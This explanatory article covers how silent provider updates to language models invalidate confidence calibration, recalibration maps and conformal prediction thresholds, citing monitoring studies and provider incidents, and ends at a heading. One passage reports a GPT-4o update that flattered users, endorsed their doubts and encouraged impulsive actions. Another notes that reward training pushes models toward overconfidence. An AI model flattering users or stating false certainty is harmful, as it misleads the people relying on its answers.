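# Keeping AI confidence estimates valid when the underlying model is silently updated

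## What does it mean for an AI's confidence to be valid?

A confidence estimate is the probability a system assigns to its prediction being right. Weather forecasters and clinical risk calculators have produced these estimates for decades. Language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots and AI agents, now produce them too, and organisations use them to decide which outputs a person should check. For example, a hospital might accept a model's billing code for a discharge letter when confidence is high and send the other letters to a clerk. Confidence estimates are valid if they match how often the predictions are right, so that about 80% of predictions made with 80% confidence are correct.

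Most of these organisations use a model run by a provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A deployer builds a product or procedure on the provider's model and acts on its outputs. The provider can swap the model, edit its instructions or alter the software that serves it. A silent update is any such change that users do not hear about. After a silent update, the deployer still uses the same cut-off for "high confidence", although all the evidence for that cut-off came from the old system.

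### Where the number comes from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The most direct kind of confidence is that probability. If the answer to a multiple-choice question is one letter, the model's confidence is the probability of that letter. Longer answers need a rule for combining token probabilities. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses their geometric mean, so that an answer does not score low merely for being long. Providers that share these probabilities usually return their logarithms, called log probabilities.

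The probability a model assigns to an answer depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang tested this with five open models and four question sets. They held each answer fixed, so its correctness didn't change, and measured its probability after different prompts. The average score was 0.149 after the question alone and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct.

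A deployer can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works with any model that outputs text, but the percentages tend to be too high. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), 11 models tested on six question sets stated 88% confidence on average but got 79% of the answers right. They were most overconfident on hard questions, while most models were underconfident on easy ones. Percentages from small models can be nearly useless. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-following models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not the answer is right.

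Agreement among repeated answers is a third source of confidence estimates. The deployer asks the model the same question many times, with some randomness in the sampling, and uses the share of the most common answer as the confidence. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) used a second model to merge replies with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. Base models, which have learned only to predict text, were well calibrated on this measure. Reinforcement learning to follow instructions broke this calibration, and so did letting the model reason step by step before answering. Commercial models generally have had such training and often reason this way, so a deployer should not treat agreement in 9 out of 10 answers as a 90% chance of being correct. Sampling ten answers also costs about ten times as much as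 sampling one.

Deployers of the strongest models often cannot use token probabilities, which leaves many of them with stated percentages and agreement. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to drop the log-probability settings from any request that uses reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always use reasoning. Anthropic's page on OpenAI SDK compatibility lists the log-probability field as always empty for OpenAI-style requests to Claude. One user reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, on Google's developer forum, that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no log probabilities, though the older 2.5 Flash still did.

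### Calibration and discrimination

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition of perfect calibration:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

Whether an AI's confidence is valid depends on both the model and the series of questions it answers. A single answer given with 80% confidence can't show whether the confidence was valid, even once we know if the answer was right. The same model may also be well calibrated on trivia and badly calibrated on law.

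Discrimination is how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged but destroys any calibration the scores had.

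An estimator can also be calibrated without discriminating between right and wrong answers. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated a set of answers, half of them right, and an estimator that gave every answer a confidence of 0.5. Its calibration was perfect, but its AUROC was 0.50, so nobody could use it to choose which answers to check.

Medicine provides a real case of the opposite failure. *Calibration* (Van Calster et al., 2019) compares two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, which other researchers had tested on 2 million British patients. The models ranked patients about equally well, with AUCs of 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would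 select 206. The overestimate would nearly double the number of men selected because applying the threshold means interpreting the score as a probability.

Accuracy is also separate from valid confidence. In one test from Michael and colleagues' study, a model guesses the age at which a person will die and states the probability that the guess is within a given number of years of the truth. American life tables give the real probability. Claude Haiku 3 scored 53.0% with an average stated confidence of 79.8%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 53.8% with an average stated confidence of 53.4%. A deployer who watched only the scores could have swapped one model for the other without noticing the difference in confidence.

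### A company with a bar at 0.90

A hypothetical company sends 1,000 questions a day to a model run by an outside provider. Answers with confidence of 0.90 or more go straight to customers, and staff review the rest. One night the provider updates the model without telling anyone.

| | Answers a day | Mean confidence | Share right | Wrong answers a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, 0.90 or more (not reviewed) | 600 | 0.95 | 95% | 30 |
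| Before, below 0.90 (reviewed) | 400 | 0.70 | 70% | 120 |
| After, 0.90 or more (not reviewed) | 800 | 0.95 | 88% | 96 |
| After, below 0.90 (reviewed) | 200 | 0.70 | 73% | 54 |

The model gets 850 of 1,000 questions right on both days, so a chart of its accuracy stays flat. But the number of wrong answers that reach customers without anyone at the company reading them rises from 30 a day to 96. The review queue halves at the same time, which looks like an improvement.

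The simplest way to see what went wrong is a reliability diagram, which groups the answers by confidence and plots the share that are right in each group against the group's mean confidence. If calibration is perfect, every point falls on the diagonal. The company's two points were on the diagonal before the update. Afterwards, the upper point was at 0.88 instead of 0.95, and the lower point was slightly above the diagonal.

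Expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one figure, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/n) · |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m, n is the total, and accₘ and confₘ are the group's accuracy and mean confidence. For the company, ECE is 0 before the update and 0.8 × 0.07 + 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.062 after it. Because ECE uses absolute values, it doesn't show whether confidence is too high or too low, so Michael and colleagues also report overconfidence, which is mean confidence minus accuracy. The company's overconfidence rises from 0 to 0.05.

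A worse defect of ECE is that an estimator can reach zero error without giving any information about individual answers, as the one that always gave 0.5 showed. It is harder to get a good Brier score this way. The Brier score is the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by giving the true probability. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) notes that such a score splits into parts, one of which is calibration error.

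Suppose, for simplicity, that every answer carries exactly the mean confidence of its group. The update then worsens the Brier score from 0.1125 to 0.1280, which is slightly worse than the 0.1275 the company would get by assigning 0.85 to every answer. Miscalibration accounts for only about 0.004 of the 0.0155 rise. The rest comes from lost discrimination, meaning that the model's confidence separates good answers from bad ones less well. Under the same assumption, the AUROC falls from 0.74 to 0.59.

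Clinical statisticians prefer a measure that separates kinds of miscalibration. Write logit(p) for ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches probabilities between 0 and 1 over the whole number line, and fit a logistic regression of the outcomes on the confidence:

logit P(correct) = a + b · logit(confidence)

Ideally, the intercept a is 0 and the slope b is 1. As Van Calster and colleagues explain, a slope below 1 means the estimates are too extreme, so high estimates are too high and low estimates are too low. The company's fit gives a = 0 and b = 1 before the update and about a = 0.59 and b = 0.48 after it.

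When a and b are both fitted, a describes only answers with a confidence of 0.5, where the logit is zero. Most of the company's answers are far from 0.5, so the positive intercept doesn't mean that the model is underconfident overall. To test whether confidence is too high overall, an analyst holds b at 1 and fits only a. The result is about −0.53, and a negative value means overconfidence. Models also sometimes state 100% confidence, and the logit of 1 is infinite, so an analyst has to cap such values, at 0.99 for example, before fitting anything.

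### Recalibration maps

If confidence is systematically off, a deployer can correct it with a recalibration map, a function that turns raw confidence into corrected confidence. The deployer fits the map on labelled cases, which have known right answers, without changing the model.

A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible answer and then converts the logits to probabilities. Temperature scaling divides each logit by a single adjustable number, T, before the conversion. A T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. The top answer stays the same, so accuracy cannot change. Guo and colleagues applied temperature scaling to a 110-layer image classifier with 100 categories and cut its expected calibration error (ECE) from 16.53% to 1.26%.

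Platt scaling adds a shift to the stretch. A deployer who has only a stated percentage c can use its logit in place of the model's internal score, and the corrected confidence q is then

logit(q) = a + b · logit(c)

which is the diagnostic equation over again. The fit that measures the miscalibration also supplies the repair. Temperature scaling of a single percentage is the special case with a = 0 and b = 1/T.

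Isotonic regression does not assume a smooth curve. It fits the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error against the outcomes. It can therefore follow odd shapes, such as a model that is right equally often when it reports 70% and 80%, but this flexibility also makes it easier to overfit. On the same image classifier, isotonic regression left an ECE of 4.99%. Matrix scaling, an extension of Platt scaling with thousands of parameters, raised the ECE above its uncorrected level to 25.49% because it overfitted the few cases available.

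None of these maps can move a low-ranked answer above a high-ranked one when applied to a single confidence score, provided the slope in Platt scaling is positive. They correct calibration but leave discrimination mostly unchanged. With a good map, the company could learn that about 88% of its 800 unreviewed answers are right, but not which 96 are wrong.

A map is also specific to the model version that produced its labelled cases. Guo and colleagues assume that the cases used to fit the map and the cases it is later applied to come from the same distribution, and an update breaks that assumption even if customers keep asking the same questions. Before the update, the company's best map leaves scores unchanged, since 0.95 already means 95%. If the company keeps that map after the update, 0.95 stays 0.95 when it should be 0.88. If the company instead fits a new map that turns 0.95 into 0.88,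 and the provider then quietly restores the old model, answers that are 95% likely to be right would fall below the bar and go to the reviewers. Kim and Kang's experiment shows that changing the prompt can cause the same problem, since a map fitted to token scores averaging 0.149 is not useful for scores averaging 0.732.

### Sets of answers

Conformal prediction produces a set of candidate answers that contains the truth with a chosen probability, say 90%, instead of trying to give each answer a correct percentage. The coverage of these sets is how often they contain the truth, and they are valid if their coverage reaches the chosen probability.

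The common version is split conformal prediction. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, lay out the recipe. Take n labelled cases that played no part in training the model. For each one compute a score that is high when the model did badly, for example 1 minus the probability it gave to the right answer. Choose the error rate α that is tolerable, and let q̂ be the

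⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉/n

quantile of the n scores, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new question, keep every candidate answer whose score is at most q̂. With 500 cases and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 451st smallest score. If that score happens to be 0.85, the set holds every option with a probability of at least 0.15.

The coverage is then at least 1 − α and, if no scores tie, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), here between 90% and 90.2%. This guarantee holds even if the model is bad, but a bad model produces large sets, and a set containing nearly every option is valid but useless. The guarantee is also an average over questions, so coverage can be 90% overall but 99% on easy questions and 70% on hard ones.

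The guarantee does need exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the n labelled cases and the new one must stay the same under any reordering. Independent draws from one distribution, which Angelopoulos and Bates assume in their theorem, are the familiar special case. If the new case is exchangeable with the 500 labelled ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the ranking, so the chance that it lands among the lowest 451 is 451/501, just over 90%.

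If the provider updates the model, the 500 scores come from the old version and the new score comes from the new version, so the cases are no longer interchangeable and the counting argument fails. The theorem no longer applies, and coverage could still be 90% or could be 75%. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) states the practical requirement that calibration scores be representative of the scores that arise in deployment. Although conformal prediction is known for working with any model, a conformal threshold therefore goes out of date when the model version changes, just as a recalibration map does.

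### Knowing which version is running

To tie a map or a threshold to a model version, a deployer has to know which version is running. Deployers request a model by name, using either an alias or a pinned version. An alias is a name that the provider may point at a newer model. For example, OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records updates to the model behind the alias chat-latest in June and August 2026, and recommends other models for production use. A pinned version is a name that the provider presents as fixed. OpenAI calls these snapshots, and its *GPT-5.6 Sol* page describes them as a way to lock in one version so that behaviour remains consistent.

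Pinned model names traditionally included a date, but a name's format no longer reliably shows whether it is pinned. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model, whereas claude-sonnet-4-6, which has the same format, is itself a pinned version. Anthropic keeps the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, fixed for each pinned name, but the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can change. Anthropic warns that these changes occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. It does not define "minor", which matters to a company that uses a confidence threshold of 0.90.

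## How often do providers change a model without saying so?

A provider can change the router, the safety filters and the sampling software around a pinned model. It can also edit the system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the user's text), store the weights in a different number format, or move the model to other chips.

| What changes | For example | Does a pinned version rule it out? |
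|---|---|---|
| Target of an alias | The name for the "latest" model moves to a new release | Yes |
| Weights | The provider trains the model further | Yes, if the provider keeps its word |
| Numerical precision | The provider stores each weight in fewer bits to save money | Unclear |
| System prompt | The provider adds an instruction to be brief | No |
| Safety filters | A stricter filter blocks more biology questions | No |
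| Routing | A flagged request goes to a weaker model | Not reliably |
| Serving software and hardware | A new compiler or chip alters the arithmetic | No |

It is unclear whether quantization, which rounds a model's weights to a lower numerical precision, counts as changing the model, because a provider could say in good faith that it is still serving the same one. Deployers who send requests through a provider's API usually write their own system prompts, so a provider's edits to its prompts mostly affect people who use finished products such as ChatGPT.

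Even in the two "yes" rows, users have to trust the provider. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out that users have no practical way to check that a pinned model stays the same. The researchers therefore built a cheap test and ran it on commercial services.

### Counting changes from outside

The test sends a model the single letter "x" every hour and tracks the log probabilities of the first token of the reply. Chauvin and colleagues ran it for more than four months on 189 endpoints (each one model served by one provider) from ten providers. They flagged a change only when the shift was both large and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. They found 37 such changes in 42.8 endpoint-years of monitoring, or 0.86 per endpoint per year.

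The rate varied a lot between providers. Fireworks AI, which hosts other developers' models, had 2.2 changes per endpoint per year, and Lambda, a competitor, had 1.9. OpenAI had none on 19 endpoints. Of the 37 changes, 34 were on open-weight models, which anyone can download and many companies host. Chauvin and colleagues find this notable because users might expect open models to be more stable, but most of the endpoints they watched belonged to companies that host open models, so most of the changes were likely to occur there anyway.

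The rates are a fairer comparison. OpenAI and xAI, the developer of the Grok models, together had one change in 9.7 endpoint-years. The other eight providers had 36 changes in 33.1 endpoint-years, or about 1.1 per endpoint per year. A company that relies on a hosted open model should therefore plan for roughly one change a year.

The test flagged no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years of data from OpenAI's endpoints, which is good evidence of stability, though not proof. If changes occur independently across endpoints and at a steady rate, a true rate as high as 0.43 changes per endpoint per year would still leave about a one-in-twenty chance of seeing none. The result also doesn't extend to OpenAI models served by other companies. The test flagged a change to GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure cloud, but none to the pinned August 2024 version that OpenAI served itself.

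Nobody outside the providers can confirm what happened in most of the 37 changes. The high threshold makes random noise an unlikely explanation, but a real change can still be harmless. In one case on the hosting service Chutes, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change to the software that splits text into tokens. Two more of the 37 are double counts, since the free and paid endpoints for the same model changed together.

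Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. None of these providers confirmed a specific change or denied making any.

The count is also incomplete. The test requires log probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, returned them. The sample has no endpoints run by Anthropic or Google. The test can also miss changes that don't affect the first token, such as one that shortens long answers.

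In a follow-up, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) avoided the need for log probabilities by using prompts for which the model's first word varies between two options. They checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days, counted only shifts that lasted at least four days, and found them at 8 endpoints (15%). The earlier study also found changes at 15% of endpoints (29 of 189), but over an average of about 12 weeks.

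The evidence is too weak to conclude that changes became several times more frequent. The new sample leaned towards cheap endpoints, the method was different, and the window was only 23 days, so one event counted more than once could distort the rate. Two of the eight changes were to DeepSeek-V3-0324, on the hosts Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. They may be related, because a third host, Together AI, announced on 23 January that it was redirecting the same model to DeepSeek-V3.1.

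Together AI's public changelog directly confirms one of the eight. On 29 January 2026 the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Chauvin, in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, calls the switch silent "though with a public announcement". The old name included a version number and kept working, so a deployer who didn't read the changelog had no reason to suspect that another model was answering.

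### Changes that providers have confirmed

Companies' own accounts of incidents are better evidence of what changed than any outside test, but they exist only for changes that caused publicly known problems.

The best-known case is OpenAI's update to the weights of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, released on 24 and 25 April 2025. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new model was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI edited the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage, and on Monday began restoring the old model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had therefore changed the model or its instructions three times in less than a week.

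OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company did not announce the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. Automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. The company has since promised to announce updates to ChatGPT's models whether or not they seem subtle, which is sensible given that it misjudged this one.

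Editing a system prompt requires no training, so one person can do it quickly. Chauvin and colleagues list three incidents in 2025 in which modified system prompts reached users of Grok on the social network X. In posts, xAI and its employee Igor Babuschkin blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the other. These incidents on X don't show that xAI's API changed at the same times.

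Anthropic's trouble in 2025 came from serving software, and nobody intended it. The software news site InfoQ (2025) summarises the company's account of three overlapping bugs:

- A routing error tied to the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August.
- A misconfiguration on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips, corrupted some output from Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 on 25–28 August and from Sonnet 4 until 2 September.
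- A compiler bug disrupted the step that finds the likeliest next tokens, and affected requests to Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Pinning a model name does not protect against faults like these, and a warning can come late. On 9 September, the blogger Simon Willison (2025) quoted a notice from Anthropic that dated the start of one bug to 5 August, five weeks earlier. The incident report on Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), records on 12 September that the company had identified the root causes. Anthropic published a full technical account on 17 September.

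In spring 2026 the changes were in products built around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes in Claude Code, its coding agent. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. On 26 March it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the model repeatedly lost the reasons for its earlier actions. On 16 April it added a system prompt instruction to keep answers short, and a later test showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three by 20 April.

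Going by Anthropic's account, the company explained only the lower reasoning effort to users, in a dialog box. It reports that the API was unaffected, which is reassuring for deployers who call a model directly, but the faults did reach the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building other agents. A deployer who builds on such a toolkit inherits its default settings, so the model's behaviour can change even when the weights and the API stay the same.

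### What users of Claude Fable 5 knew, and when

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with two kinds of safeguard. If a filter detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to train a copy of the model on its outputs, the request went to a weaker model and the user saw a notice. If the request concerned the development of frontier language models, Fable 5 itself answered, but less well, and the user saw no notice.

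Anthropic disclosed the hidden safeguard on launch day in the system card, a 319-page safety document. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original passage, which lists three possible methods: changing the prompt, steering vectors (adjustments to the model's internal activity as it runs) and light retraining. Anthropic said the safeguard affected about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). Users could learn from the card that the safeguard existed but could not tell whether it had weakened a particular answer.

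*After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) conflates the two mechanisms by describing the hidden safeguard as a silent switch to a less capable model. According to the original wording, which Willison (2026) reproduces, Fable 5 would "not fall back to a different model". Checking which model answered would therefore not have revealed the safeguard, because an accurate label would still have read Fable 5.

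Researchers objected loudly, and Anthropic partly backed down on 10 June. It told Fortune that from that week flagged requests would visibly fall back to another model, Opus 4.8, and that the API would return a reason for each refusal. Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" but kept the restriction.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), revised on 11 June, describes a new arrangement in which app users learn which model handled their request. By default, the API refuses a request rather than switching models, and gives a reason. Deployers can choose automatic fallback instead, and the response then records the switch. Deployers who keep these records can separate the two models' answers before judging either model's confidence.

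The filters have kept changing under the same model name. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says the biology filter was updated on Anthropic's own platform on 6 August 2026, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds to follow. For a while, the same model could refuse different questions depending on where a deployer bought it. The fallback model has also changed. Flagged biology requests may now go to Opus 5, while cybersecurity requests may still go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic discloses these changes on a help page, but a deployer would have to know to check it.

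### Complaints are weaker evidence

Users often suspect that a provider has quietly made a model worse, and in both of Anthropic's quality incidents they had noticed a real problem. They were less reliable about the cause. In 2025 some accused the company of degrading Claude to save money. Anthropic replied, in a passage Willison quotes, that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and that bugs alone were to blame. Outsiders can't verify that denial, but the bugs Anthropic described explain why different users saw different symptoms.

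User complaints are most useful when they include data. During the Claude Code trouble, a user named Stella Laurenzo published an audit of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, the actions an agent takes with other software. She found that Claude had moved from researching a problem first towards editing code straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. InfoQ (2026) judged that her symptoms closely matched Anthropic's later findings, though the company did not confirm every claim. Her audit is good evidence that the product behaved differently. New weights were not the cause, but the audit alone could not have ruled them out or shown whether the cause was a lower effort setting or a bug.

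Anthropic began investigating reports of problems in early March but at first couldn't distinguish them from the usual variation in user feedback, and neither its tests nor its employees' own use reproduced the problems. If a provider with full access needs weeks to establish that a change did harm, a deployer can't expect to do so from an impression of a few odd answers.

A 2023 comparison of ChatGPT versions by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou was an early attempt to measure such changes, but it is now mainly of historical interest. Chauvin and colleagues object that it compared explicitly different versions and that its method takes thousands of queries. A deployer can therefore learn something from it about moving between releases, but not about whether a pinned version stays fixed. A 2022 study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou is more relevant. They tested machine-learning services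 from before language models were in wide use and found significant shifts in a third of them.

None of this shows how often complaints are right. Providers publish investigations when they find a fault but rarely when they find nothing, so the confirmed cases may overstate how perceptive users are. They also overstate the harm of a typical silent update, since providers seldom publicly explain an update that nobody notices.

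## Why can an update spoil confidence while accuracy holds?

A model answers a multiple-choice question by picking the option with the highest score, and its confidence depends on how far ahead that option is. An update can therefore change the confidence in thousands of answers without changing any of the answers.

With two options, the confidence in the leading one is 1/(1 + e^(−γ)), where γ is the gap between the two logits. A gap of 2 gives a confidence of 0.88. If an update widens the gap to 2.4, confidence rises to 0.92, and the answer now passes a threshold of 0.90. To reverse the answer, the update would have to shrink the gap by more than 2, over five times as large a change. In *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) prove that, with any number of options, the top answer stays the same as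 long as every logit moves by less than half the gap between the top two. Small changes in the logits can therefore reverse an answer only when the top two are close, but they can alter the confidence in every answer.

An update's changes do more damage when they all shift confidence the same way, because changes in random directions would partly cancel out. Suppose a two-option model is perfectly calibrated and an update doubles every gap between the two options' logits. The model picks the same answers, so its accuracy is unchanged, but an answer that used to have a confidence of 0.75 now has 0.90. A deployer who accepts answers with a confidence of at least 0.90 will now accept these answers, even though they are right only 75% of the time.

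Conformal sets fail in the same way. Suppose a set includes every option with a probability of at least 0.15, and the model gives 0.80 to a wrong option and 0.20 to the right one. The set includes the right option. If an update doubles the gap between the two logits, the right option's probability falls to about 0.06 and the set no longer includes it. Coverage drops, but accuracy stays the same because the model's top answer was wrong both times.

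More generally, let F(t) be the share of questions on which the right answer's conformal score is at most t. Coverage at the threshold q̂ is then F(q̂), and an update changes it by

|F_new(q̂) − F_old(q̂)| ≤ max over t of |F_new(t) − F_old(t)|

The formula doesn't include accuracy. Its right-hand side is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance, the largest vertical gap between the old and new curves.

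### What repeated fine-tuning did to coverage

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Continual Calibration*, measured how far coverage falls in practice. They fine-tuned five open models, meaning that they trained them further on specialised data. The models were Pythia with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, Llama-3 with 1 and 8 billion, and Mistral with 7 billion. Each model went through eight sequences of tasks. Two rotated through GLUE and SuperGLUE, standard collections of language-understanding tests. Others moved from general questions to law, medicine or computer code, raised the difficulty of exam questions, changed the topic of news articles, or mixed several of these shifts.

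Each task had 10,000 training examples. The researchers used LoRA, which adds a small set of weights to the model and trains only those. They set conformal thresholds for 90% coverage, kept the old thresholds as training continued, and retested the model on earlier tasks after every step. They ran each combination of model and sequence three times.

Across the seven sequences with fixed answer options, the models lost an average of 20.6 percentage points of coverage (the share of prediction sets that contain the correct answer) and 5.4 points of accuracy by the end. Shihab and colleagues report an average ratio of coverage loss to accuracy loss of 3.4, although dividing those two averages gives 3.8. In the most lopsided case, Llama-3 8B's coverage fell from 0.92 to 0.61 over five tasks, against a target of 0.90, while its accuracy stayed within three points of its starting value.

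Protecting accuracy did little to protect coverage. The researchers ran the mixed sequence on Llama-3 8B with ten methods designed to stop a model from forgetting earlier tasks. The method that best preserved accuracy mixed old training examples with new ones. It cut the accuracy loss from 8.3 points to 1.7, but cut the coverage loss only from 33.1 points to 22.8. A provider that checked only accuracy before releasing such an update would have seen almost nothing wrong. Fitting new thresholds to the updated model restored nearly all the coverage, so the scores had kept most of their information.

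The run that Shihab and colleagues describe in most detail calls for more caution, because accuracy had little room to fall. After they trained Pythia-1.4B on SST-2, a test of whether film reviews are positive, its coverage on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 0.87 to 0.34. Accuracy on MNLI changed by only two points, but it had started at 30%, below the roughly 33% expected from guessing among three possible answers. After training on another task, coverage on MNLI rose to 1.00. This is also a calibration failure, because the sets were built for 90% coverage and now included more answers than they needed to.

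The same run provides the evidence about the mechanism. For each task and training step, the researchers compared the change in coverage with the change in accuracy and with the KS distance between the old and new scores. The KS distance explained 89% of the variance in coverage change, and the change in accuracy explained 18%. The 89% partly reflects how the two measures are defined, since the change in coverage is the vertical gap between two curves at one point and the KS distance is their largest vertical gap. The 18% is more useful to a deployer because it means that watching accuracy would have given little warning. Both figures come from one small model that started at or below chance on three of the six tasks.

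It is unclear how far the results extend to commercial models, which have far more than 8 billion parameters. The two largest models in the study lost more coverage than the other three (22 to 25 points on average, against 18 to 21) but less accuracy. Shihab and colleagues suggest that larger models have sharper probabilities, so a small change in weights moves the scores further. That is plausible, but five models from three families are too few to separate the effect of size from that of their other differences.

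The tasks were also narrow. Most had fixed answer options, and for code the researchers had to use a rough substitute for coverage. Training on one narrow task at a time is probably a harsher update than a provider would make to a general-purpose model. The researchers also made every update themselves, so they knew when to check for changes.

### Why further training tends to produce overconfidence

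A commercial update is more likely to change a model's post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Post-training usually includes reinforcement learning, which makes good answers more likely by rewarding them. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, this training also pushes the model towards certainty.

To see why, imagine a group of questions that the model cannot tell apart, where option A is right 70% of the time and option B 30%. A model that picks A with probability p earns an expected reward of

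0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

Suppose that, on questions of a certain kind, one of two answers is right 70% of the time, and a model gives that answer with probability p. Accuracy is highest at p = 1. A model that starts at p = 0.7 is perfectly calibrated but right only 58% of the time. Training moves it to p = 1, where it is right 70% of the time but assigns its answer a probability of 100%, so accuracy improves while calibration gets much worse. Agreement among repeated answers also rises to 100%, because the model now gives the same answer every time.

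Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) give a more general proof in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. Their proof implies that the best policy puts no probability on wrong answers to the training questions. The model can then carry this certainty over to new questions that it gets wrong. They also conclude that the best policy must put all its probability on a single correct response, which is too strong, because spreading it over several correct responses would earn the same reward.

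In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, and tested it on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model was already badly overconfident, and training made this worse even as its reasoning improved. Its average confidence climbed from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the part of its calibration error that comes from overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

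Training on human preferences has a similar bias for a different reason. It often relies on a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of people. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) summarises evidence that reward models favour confident responses whether or not they are correct. Providers' tests may not catch this. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model that always guesses scores at least as well as one that sometimes answers "I don't know".

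Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, come closest to separating a change in confidence from a change in answers. They compared base models with their post-trained versions on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. On questions where Llama-3.1-8B gave the same answer before and after post-training, the two versions processed the question similarly through nearly all their layers, but the post-trained version was more confident in the end. Luo and colleagues call this confidence drift. Expected calibration error (ECE) after post-training ranged from 10.8% for Llama-3.1-8B to 23.8% for Gemma-3-27B.

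Overconfidence is not inevitable. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, left models much better calibrated than GRPO did, though GRPO improved accuracy more. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a method that has the model state its confidence and adds a proper scoring rule to the reward. The method improved calibration substantially and kept accuracy high. Ma and colleagues tested the same method and found it noticeably less accurate than GRPO, so they rewarded the answer and the stated confidence separately. Their version matched GRPO's accuracy and cut Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.435 to 0.128.

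A deployer therefore can't assume the next update will make a model more overconfident. Most of these studies compare a model before and after a stage of training, whereas a silent update usually replaces one finished assistant with another. If the provider has started to reward calibration, the new model may be better calibrated, and a recalibration map fitted to the old one would overcorrect.

### Rounding the weights and rewording the prompt

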